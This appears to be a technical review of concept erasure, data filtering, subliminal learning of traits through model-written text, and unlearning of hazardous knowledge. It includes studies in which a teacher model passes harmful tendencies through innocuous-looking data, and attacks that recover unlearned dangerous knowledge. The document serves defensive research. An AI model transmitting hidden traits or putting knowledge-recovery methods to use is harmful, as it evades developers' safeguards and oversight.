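Avitan and colleagues tested the method on 13 language models with three concepts, and on 40 facial attributes in images. For each concept, they chose others that the edit should preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. They measured leakage as how much more accurately a new neural probe predicted the erased concept than always giving the most common answer would. In the language models, with at most one percentage point of accuracy lost on the preserved concepts, leakage averaged 18.3 points after LEACE and 1.6 after MANCE++. When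 they allowed a loss of up to five points, it averaged 0.0 after MANCE++. These averages omit settings in which a method couldn't stay within the allowed loss. For MANCE++, that was six of 39 settings at the one-point limit and one at the five-point limit. Steps of similar size that weren't restricted to natural directions left 6 to 10 points of leakage and exceeded the limit more often.

Correlation still made erasure harder. Gender correlates strongly with profession, and when the loss was limited to one point, MANCE++ reduced the gender probe to chance on only three of the 13 models. With a five-point limit, it did so on 12. On images, MANCE++ stayed within the one-point limit for 39 of 40 attributes when the preserved attributes were those least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated.

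MANCE offers no formal guarantee, and it took about eight minutes on one high-end graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for LEACE. Avitan and colleagues' probe was at chance across all biographies, but this doesn't rule out gender leakage within each profession, which they didn't measure. The proof by He and colleagues implies that if gender were independent of the edited vectors overall while profession stayed readable, gender would still be partly readable among people in the same profession.

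### MUtE

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) first predicts which concept group a vector belongs to, then applies a transformation made for that group. Each transformation repeatedly rotates and reshapes the group's vectors until they have the same bell-shaped distribution as every other group's. The transformations are reversible, so little information is lost within each group.

If the prediction is always right and the process runs long enough, the groups become indistinguishable and erasure is perfect. When the prediction is wrong, the vector goes through the wrong transformation and the groups never match exactly. In a synthetic test where the original groups overlapped, a probe's accuracy still fell from 81% to chance, but the misclassified points moved in roughly the opposite direction from the correct one. The method handles only one concept at a time, and that concept must have a fixed set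 of categories rather than continuous values.

On the biographies, profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 70.2%, compared with 51.2% after KRaM. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.164 to 0.091. The difference in the rates at which it assigned professions to men and women fell from 0.572 to 0.391. Full independence would have reduced that difference to zero, so the erasure was incomplete.

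Because the transformations are reversible, MUtE can also map a man's vector into the shared cloud and then apply the inverse of the women's transformation, which approximates the representation his biography would have had if he were a woman. Saillenfest trained profession classifiers on 50,000 original vectors and their counterparts, without erasing anything. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1%, and the gap in correct answers between men and women fell from 0.171 to 0.105. The difference in the rates at which men and women were assigned each profession fell less, from 0.568 to 0.470. Adding the edited vectors to the training data kept much more accuracy than erasing gender and reduced the gap in correct answers by nearly as much.

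## How a filtered concept returns through other text

Filtering, much like erasure, can fail because what remains may still carry the concept. A language model can gain knowledge of a filtered subject from passages the filter missed, from text that helps with the subject without mentioning it, or from a document that a user supplies. It can also pick up an unwanted tendency from harmless-looking text written by another model that has that tendency.

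### Text that the filter missed

GPT-2 learned its French from pages that were almost entirely English. On one page, the writer ends an English sentence with "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". A filter that sorted whole pages by language would have kept that page, and the model could later produce basic French when given the right prompt.

To measure how much such mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford took the output of their best medical-token classifier and flipped some of its labels at random before filtering. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping a share r of its labels raises the error rate to

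0.11·(1 − r) + 0.89·r

so flipping a tenth of them raises it from 11% to 18.8%. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective, while at high error rates further mistakes mattered less. Real errors may do more harm than random ones in some subjects, because they are systematic. If a classifier consistently overlooks one branch of medicine, the model can still learn that branch.

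A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold at which the filter removes a token. As an invented example, suppose a corpus has 10 million medical tokens and 90 million others. At the usual threshold, the filter removes 90% of the medical tokens and 2% of the others, leaving 1 million and 88.2 million. At a lower threshold, it removes 99% and 30%, leaving 0.1 million and 63 million. The lower threshold therefore leaves a tenth as much medical text but more than two-thirds as much other text. Large models can learn general skills from less text, which is why Rathi and Radford's stricter filters worked best with them.

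Token classifiers can also correct some of the mistakes in their own training labels. Rathi and Radford had a weak classifier label text and then trained a much larger one on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the weak one when both judged tokens, but less accurate when both judged whole documents. In all their experiments, the original labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer building the most capable model available would have no stronger model to provide labels. Developers can instead confine what a model learns about a subject to one part of the network during training, which in principle tolerates imperfect labels.

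### Text that teaches a subject without mentioning it

Even a perfect medical classifier would remove only text about medicine, and other text can also improve a model's medical ability. The evidence comes from influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had been given slightly more weight. Rathi and Radford cite 2023 work by Grosse and colleagues in which some examples influenced a capability without containing the relevant knowledge. Influence also varied greatly between tokens in the same document. A filter trained to recognise a subject therefore only approximates the developer's goal of removing whatever makes the model better at that subject.

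The approximation worked well for medicine, since the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. But those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and larger ones may infer more from the remaining text. For example, a corpus might omit a town's location but include its distance from enough other towns to locate it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites several studies in which language models drew general conclusions from such scattered facts. It lists as open questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that passed a filter, and whether larger models need more extensive filtering. It also cites a report that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Without details of the filter, outsiders can't tell whether the failure came from text the filter missed, from inference or from something else.

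In models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They think filtering would still be useful then, because a monitoring system would have more to detect if a model had to work out the missing knowledge step by step. They also suggest choosing what to remove by its estimated influence instead of its subject, but they didn't test this.

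In a related case, O'Brien and colleagues added false biology papers to their training data, and this often raised test scores even though the papers didn't contain the facts. The more obviously false version repeatedly used concepts from school-level cell biology, so it can hardly have taught virology. That fits the researchers' suspicion that the models were using clues in the test. Models trained on the papers did seem slightly slower to learn the real material during later fine-tuning, but the researchers had hoped for a larger benefit because Anthropic's alignment team had earlier reported success with a similar idea.

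### Text supplied at run time

A filtered model can still use a fact missing from its training data if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biology abstracts. Filtered models could use the abstracts they were given, but adding circuit breaking largely prevented this.

That combination worked only while the model's weights were unchanged. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested worked when an attacker could both fine-tune the model and give it the relevant passage.

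O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find dangerous information, a person can use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This is persuasive when a fact itself is dangerous, but less so when the model can combine or apply what it reads better than the person could. Rathi and Radford raise the similar possibility that a sufficiently capable model might pick up a missing skill from a few examples in its prompt.

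### Text written by a model that has the trait

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) showed that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. In one experiment, the researchers used a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) to tell a "teacher" model that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the researchers fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the results. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher with broadly harmful tendencies also passed them on through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

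Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from those of the shared original model by a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its weights change by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

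Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The theorem covers only one small step and requires the two models to start from the same weights. A model with different starting weights has a different J, and Δ has no particular meaning for it.

Numbers are an unusual kind of training text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary sentences instead. The researchers wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals and had the teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrase them without changing their meaning, while a system prompt told it to love a particular animal. A second model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained words related to the animal. A third model checked a sample of the remaining paraphrases and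 rejected only about 2%.

They fine-tuned each student on 10,000 paraphrases and compared these students with others trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the first group named their teacher's animal as their favourite.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
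| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

In the last column, a teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased sentences such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing", and its students still came to prefer dolphins. This test is weaker than it looks, because hostile sentences from the neutral teacher didn't make students like dolphins any less, so the trait had little to overcome. No person checked whether the paraphrases were faithful. But a developer who screened this text for any mention of a favourite animal would have found nothing to remove.

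Rewording the teacher's text doesn't reliably stop the student from acquiring the teacher's trait. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), students often acquired the trait from paraphrased versions of the biased data. Freezing some of the student's layers helped only partly, and freezing more meant losing more of the skill the data was meant to teach. A modified training procedure worked better, reducing the transfer while keeping much of that skill.

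### Is low-rank fine-tuning the cause?

Most experiments with open-weight models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its size. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

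In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA rank used to fine-tune Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B. The effect was weak at very low ranks, peaked, then fell as rank increased. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, while preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student with few adjustable directions reproduces the teacher's numbers by adopting the preference entangled with them, instead of learning which numbers are common.

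The preference also depended heavily on context. A student fine-tuned at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt chose wolves 50.4% of the time under that prompt and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. The original model chose them 8.9% of the time. Applying the learned change only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. A developer who tested the student under a different prompt could therefore miss the preference.

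Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account of the mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Telling the teacher to love cats has roughly the effect of adding such a vector, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a closely aligned one. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, its numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the student's preference. Preferences for animals whose vectors couldn't shift the model's answers didn't transfer.

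Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of three models. They saw none with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) either. SGD applies the same learning rate to every weight, whereas the usual optimisers adjust it for each one. In their experiments, a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the weak signal from the teacher.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nonetheless obtained transfer with full fine-tuning and plain SGD together, using a much higher learning rate than the usual optimiser needs. Low-rank training therefore isn't necessary for the effect, and the dispute is now mainly about whether better settings would have prevented the earlier failures. Blank and colleagues knew of another group's success with SGD but couldn't reproduce it. Tang and colleagues used Pythia-160M, which is more than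 forty times smaller than Qwen2.5-7B and has no chat training, so full fine-tuning may still suppress the effect in larger chat models. The strongest results, on OpenAI's models, don't settle the dispute because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Results also vary between models, and nobody has explained why. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues found one using low-rank training. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma, and essentially none in Ministral.

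The effect would matter even if it were limited to low-rank training, because many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA. For filtering a pretraining corpus, the important question is whether a trait can pass to a model with different starting weights. These studies fine-tuned existing models and didn't pretrain new ones on a teacher's text.

### Transfer between model families

The original experiments found no reliable transfer between different base models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, according to Anthropic's 2025 summary of the work. Under Blank and colleagues' account, transfer between different models should be unreliable because they represent the same concept with different vectors. In their tests, a steering vector usually helped a model predict its own trait-influenced text, but helped much less with another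 model's text.

Draganov and colleagues reported a different result in *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025). They used normal-looking text to pass on positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Ronald Reagan to models from other families. But Gisler and colleagues note that the text still contained associations with those subjects after filtering, so a better filter might have removed them.

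Tang and colleagues tested number lists, which leave much less room for such hints. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose training data is public, and changed one shared property at a time. They scored each student by the probability it gave to the teacher's animal, and counted a run as successful if its score was higher than in every control run. The last column covers only successful runs.

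| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

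Transfer occurs across model families. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 runs succeeded, and chance alone would rarely have produced more than 229. But the usual gain was small, and Pythia's strongest results between different models often came after enough training to damage the student's general ability to predict text.

Part of the signal may be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. Within the same model, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers mostly destroyed the effect, so the signal may differ between models.

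Transfer was more consistent when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But with this method the student can learn the teacher's raised probability for "bear" directly, even if the word never appears in the text. When the researchers left animal names out of the training signal, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model. A developer who trains on another model's probabilities therefore has to control those probabilities as well as the text.

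These studies all concern tendencies, mostly simple preferences. None shows a body of knowledge, such as virology, passing through unrelated text. Most of the detailed work on transfer between different models used small models, and it is unknown whether harmful tendencies would pass between large models from different families through well-filtered text.

### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

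A developer can't test for a trait that nobody has thought of. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find such traits by comparing what a student learns from several datasets generated by the same teacher. They first showed that a teacher's animal preferences can pass to a student through eight kinds of task, seven of which they devised. The tasks included sequences of colours, names and minerals, and summaries of news stories. The strength of the effect varied widely, and summaries passed on a love of whales almost every time but a love of giraffes not at all.

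Their method, STIFLE, assumes that a trait changes the student's weights in much the same way whatever the task, while useful skills vary from task to task. It fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and records the changes in its weights. With Δ̄ for the average change and S for the covariance of the changes across datasets, the estimated trait direction is proportional to

S⁻¹Δ̄

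If the directions vary independently, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose a trait contributes 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a skill contributes 5 on average with a standard deviation of 2. The trait then scores 1/0.01 = 100 and the skill scores 5/4 = 1.25, so the trait stands out even though its average contribution is smaller.

Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from a student trained on a tenth. On the tasks they scored, removing some amount of it eliminated the animal preference while preserving performance. Moving the weights much further along the same line made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would reveal the trait to someone who didn't know what to look for.

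The method always returns some direction, so a person has to check whether it represents a trait. It also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher. Egan and colleagues tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 LoRA. They did not test it on traits that appear only under particular conditions.

Gisler and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of recording which model wrote each piece of training text and testing that model for unwanted traits. Testing this teacher model helps, but it doesn't fully predict what a student trained on its text will acquire. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on documents that stated it either at the start or at the end. Both groups ended up about equally biased, but the teachers whose documents stated the preference at the start passed on much less of it.

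## Scrambling dangerous knowledge in a trained language model

A developer who has already trained a model would have to retrain it from scratch to filter its pretraining corpus, so the remaining option is to edit the model's weights. LEACE is a poor tool for this because it equalises the means of labelled groups. A fact such as "variola virus causes smallpox" doesn't sort texts into groups, so there are no means to equalise.

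A text can be labeled as about virology or not, and LEACE could erase that distinction, but the model might then lose the ability to recognize the topic and keep the facts. Treating every fact as its own concept wouldn't work either. At up to one direction per fact, erasing 5,000 unrelated facts could use up all 4,096 dimensions of the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open-weight model. A developer also can't remove virology by deleting a few weights, because a language model's knowledge is spread across its weights and entangled with other knowledge, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026).

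Researchers instead fine-tune the model to change how it processes text from the domain it should forget, while processing all other text as before. These methods don't try to locate the facts within the model.

### Pushing activations toward a random vector

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. They draw a random vector u of length 1 before training and keep it fixed. At one chosen layer, let h(t) be the edited model's activation for token t and h₀(t) the original model's. The loss has two parts:

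forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over forget-domain tokens

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over other tokens

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

The first part pulls every forget-domain activation toward the same long vector, and the second keeps the other activations close to their original values. Li and colleagues chose a long vector because their experiments suggested that later layers process unusually large activations poorly.

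In an invented two-coordinate example, let u = (0.6, 0.8), c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. The target is then (3.9, 5.2), and a forget-domain activation at (0.9, 0.2) adds 3² + 5² = 34 to the loss. Moving a retained activation by 0.17 would add about as much, since 1,200 × 0.17² ≈ 35. Training therefore favours changes that affect almost only forget-domain text.

RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. For biology, the forget text was the papers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, and for cybersecurity it was passages from GitHub. The retain text was Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology text, but RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, because similar text risked teaching the model the removed material again.

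The table gives accuracy before and after RMU. WMDP-Cyber tests knowledge useful for hacking, and MMLU is a broad exam of general knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on all three.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

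Overall MMLU accuracy dropped only slightly, but the loss was larger in subjects close to the forget domain. Zephyr kept its accuracy on college biology and computer science but lost much of it on introductory virology and computer security. Wikipedia was the only retain text, so training did not teach the model to distinguish dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to pick the right answer to each question from the edited model's activations. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. An early version of the method also resisted an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to the prompt. The attack succeeded on the original Yi 34B within 50 steps, while the edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

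### Circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues extended RMU in 2024 to harmful requests in general, and called their method circuit breaking. It has no fixed target. A forget-domain activation only has to end up at right angles to what it was in the original model:

forget loss = average of max(0, cos(h(t), h₀(t)))

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the maximum of the cosine and zero means the loss stops falling once the vectors are at right angles. Without the maximum, training would push the activation towards −h₀(t), which carries the same information as h₀(t) with the sign reversed. As in RMU, a second term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. Training adjusts only low-rank adapters, as in LoRA, and leaves the original weights frozen.

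An attacker can look for a prompt that nudges the activations back to a state in which the model answers. Latent adversarial training prepares the model for this by simulating the nudge directly. Each training step first finds the small change δ to the activations that most weakens the defence, and then updates the weights so that the defence holds anyway:

min over weights, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss(h + δ)

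This has the same structure as the game in R-LACE, except that the opponent disturbs the activations instead of training a probe. Developers don't have to foresee particular prompts, since any prompt acts through the activations. But the training covers only disturbances up to size ε, and an attacker who can fine-tune the weights isn't bound by that limit. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking with and without this addition.

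### Using the model's own judgement

RMU and circuit breaking specify what the activations should look like but not what the model should write. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, instead specifies the output. It trains the model to write about the forget domain as it would when predicting text by a novice.

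A language model can act as a classifier. If a text becomes more probable after the words "written by an expert in bioweapons" than after "written by a novice", then by Bayes' rule the model treats the text as evidence of an expert. ELM uses this judgement to define a target distribution for the next word x:

target(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

All three probabilities come from the original model and also depend on the preceding text. The exponent η sets the strength of the edit. Here is an invented example with three possible next words and η = 1:

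| Next word | No prefix | Expert | Novice | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capsid | 50% | 60% | 30% | 20.8% |
| germ | 30% | 20% | 50% | 62.5% |
| the | 20% | 20% | 20% | 16.7% |

The technical word becomes less likely, while the probability of the word that reveals nothing about expertise barely changes. Gandikota and colleagues settled on η = 500, which would give "germ" almost all the probability in this example.

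ELM trains low-rank adapters in layers 4 to 7 to match the target distribution, because earlier work had located factual recall in early and middle layers. A retain term keeps the model's predictions on other text unchanged. Smaller models also need a third term, which trains them on text sampled from the target distribution. Without it, they write gibberish about the erased subject. The next table compares ELM with RMU on two models. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate model predicts the text that the edited model writes about the forget domain, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

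| | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, original | 71.3% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMU | 46.2% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM | 32.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |

On Zephyr, ELM and RMU remove about the same amount of dangerous knowledge, and ELM's text is more fluent. On Llama, RMU's text looks more fluent, but RMU removes much less. The Llama comparison is less reliable because Gandikota and colleagues had to tune RMU themselves, whereas for Zephyr they used the model that Li and colleagues had released.

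The model's judgement matters to the result, at least for biology. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the target with random values, Zephyr still scored 57.9% on WMDP-Bio, though its cybersecurity score fell almost as far as with the real target. The method somewhat lowers accuracy on neighbouring subjects, and the edited model often writes fluent text that makes little sense. Fine-tuning the edited model on the original forget text raised its biology score from 29.7% to 42.2%, recovering just over a third of what the edit had removed.

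### How these methods differ from concept erasure

RMU, circuit breaking and ELM offer no guarantee comparable to LEACE's. Each lowers a training loss, but no theorem shows that a low loss limits what an attacker can recover. Even if training reached the lowest possible loss, these methods would not provide an equivalent guarantee.

| Method | What training aims for | What could remain at the lowest forget loss |
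|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Equal means for the concept groups | Nonlinear information about the concept |
| RMU | One fixed vector for all forget-domain tokens | Nothing that distinguishes those tokens at the chosen layer |
| Circuit breaking | A right angle to the original activation | Possibly everything |
| ELM | The outputs of a supposed novice | Possibly everything, inside the model |

The toy data shows how the entry for circuit breaking is possible. Rotating every vector by 90 degrees, so that (x1, x2) becomes (−x2, x1), puts each one at right angles to its original and makes the forget loss zero, but a linear probe can still read gender and profession perfectly. A network that received the rotated vectors would not process them correctly until it learned to rotate them back.

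RMU's ideal is stricter than LEACE's, because identical vectors would defeat nonlinear predictors too, but actual training stops well short of it. Evidence also suggests that the forget loss mainly redirects activations, and that where it sends them affects the model's behavior. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports replacing RMU's random vector with one associated with truthful answers. The edited Zephyr and Mistral models still did worse on WMDP, but they became more truthful on a separate test.

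Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of unlearning. The model may merely stop expressing the knowledge, its representations of the knowledge may weaken, or it may become equivalent to a model retrained without data from the domain to be forgotten. They argue that removing hazardous knowledge requires the third, and that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it.

### A thin layer over intact abilities

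Unlearning is a small change compared with the training that produced the model. ELM's adapters have rank 4, change only four layers, and are trained on at most 3.5 million characters of biology text. An edit this small is very unlikely to remove everything the model knows about viruses. Training can more easily add a rule that detects the subject and disrupts later processing. The knowledge then stays in the weights, and an attacker only has to disable the rule to recover it.

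*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, tested this on Zephyr. On hazardous prompts, the original and edited models had similar activations up to the layer that RMU targets, where the edited model's activations suddenly became much longer. The note calls the added vector "junk". It estimated the junk direction separately for biology and cybersecurity by averaging the difference between the two models' activations, then projected both directions out of the edited model's activations.

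The edited model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the score it had lost on WMDP-Bio and 45% of the score it had lost on WMDP-Cyber. Based on Li and colleagues' figures, this puts its scores at about 54% and 35%. The repair deletes a direction using the same kind of projection as INLP, but here the deletion restores knowledge.

The rest of the loss remained after the junk was removed. The note suggests that RMU takes neurons that used to help with hazardous questions and makes them write junk instead, so their old contribution disappears. Preliminary checks were inconclusive. Finding the junk direction also required the original model, which an attacker might not have. One of the WMDP researchers replied that they had designed RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights private. Such a company can apply RMU after a customer fine-tunes the model and before the customer uses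 it.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports a similar recovery for RMU and for some methods that act on outputs. Removing a direction reversed 64% of the loss caused by negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to disprefer the text it should forget. Two other methods showed no confirmed recovery, so a single removable direction doesn't explain every case.

### Why some changes are cheap to reverse

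Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer another explanation for why fine-tuning can reverse unlearning. They calculated the principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the forget text. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components held most of the variance. Unlearning moved the activations mainly along those components, and later fine-tuning on forget-domain text often undid more than 90% of that movement. It undid much less of the movement along the minor components.

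Two theorems, published in May 2026, derive this pattern. Let v_k be the k-th component, σ_k² the variance along it, and h_u the activation after unlearning. The first theorem says that the average squared change along a component is proportional to its variance, apart from a small error:

E[((h_u − h₀)·v_k)²] ∝ σ_k²

The second says how much of that change an attacker reverses in T steps of fine-tuning, where a is a positive constant:

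share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−a·σ_k²·T)

Suppose a·σ_k² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 20 steps, the attacker has reversed 86% of the change along the dominant component but only 2% along the minor one, where reaching 86% would take 2,000 steps. Training errors vary most along the directions in which the activations vary most, so both unlearning and relearning act mainly along those directions. As a result, unlearning mostly makes the changes that an attacker can reverse fastest.

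The proofs treat the network as approximately linear near its original weights and assume that the attacker's text varies along the same directions as the forget text. For RMU, they also treat the target vector as small random noise, although RMU deliberately uses a large one. Xiao and colleagues measured the same pattern for RMU, so the conclusion may hold even though this assumption fits poorly. Taken literally, the second formula also implies that training on related texts eventually restores everything. Xiao and colleagues counter that minor components encode quirks of individual texts, so such training gives no consistent signal for restoring them.

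### Confining the edit to minor components

The remedy subtracts the average direction and the leading components from each activation before computing the unlearning loss. Changes along these dominant directions then don't lower the loss, so training has to change the activations along the minor ones.

To test whether a model keeps facts after unlearning, Xiao and colleagues unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them and asked about the other 20%. If the model recovers the held-out facts, it must have kept them in some form, because the attacker's fine-tuning data didn't include them. They unlearned the facts with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a method related to circuit breaking that acts on the output of a layer's feed-forward block. The loss for MLP Breaking is max(0, h·h₀ / ‖h₀‖²), which training can also lower by shrinking the activation without changing its direction.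 They combined both methods with CIR, an existing technique that removes the dominant directions from the weight updates instead of from the loss. They measured accuracy as the average probability that the model gives to the right answer.

| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, after attack | Bio, unlearned | Bio, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
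| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biology ones, so the attack restored most of the accuracy that plain RMU had removed. Confining the loss to minor components lowered accuracy after the attack by only 0.7 to 3.8 points on its own, and by a further 3.3 to 8.1 points when added to CIR. For MLP Breaking, CIR accounts for most of the total improvement.

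A control supports the explanation. When Xiao and colleagues removed random directions or middle-ranking components, cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was about 37%, compared with 31.6% when they removed the dominant components. But the held-out sets contain only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so differences of a few points may not mean much. An alternative addition to CIR, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, did better on cybersecurity (28.5% after the attack) and worse on biology (31.4%).

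### A secret that came back within three steps

Li and colleagues trained probes to find the right answer to a question, and took the probes' failure as a sign that RMU had made the knowledge unrecoverable. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, instead trained probes to tell memorised text from similar text that the model hadn't memorised. Such a probe can succeed without revealing what the text says.

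They worked partly with a tiny transformer of about 800,000 weights. One version memorised nine strings, so they could test the probe on a string left out of its training. An established method for editing facts cut the model's probability of completing the strings from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, yet the best probe's accuracy stayed at 100%. They also trained the model to imitate another that had never memorised the strings. Its outputs came to match the other model's, but a probe still reached 92% accuracy on it, compared with 66% on the other model.

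Their own method trains the model against the direction that the probe reads. After this training, a new probe's accuracy at the last layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, fell to 0%. A probe that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because an attacker can reverse its answers. An auditor who checked only for low accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was completely erased.

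For the relearning test, Rupa and Andy edited the tiny model to suppress a memorised secret, then trained it on the secret until the secret's probability passed 0.90. This took one gradient step after an edit to part of the attention mechanism, and two or three after edits elsewhere. The probe's accuracy on the edited model was 100% throughout.

The result is not conclusive evidence that the secret survived the edit. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that the probe has only one memorised string to recognise, so perfect accuracy is almost guaranteed. The attacker's fine-tuning text also contained the secret, and they do not report how many steps a model that had never seen it would need to learn it. Xiao and colleagues' test on held-out facts is better evidence that knowledge survives unlearning. When Rupa and Andy fine-tuned the edited model on background text without the secret, the secret's probability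 stayed below 0.003 for all 50 steps.

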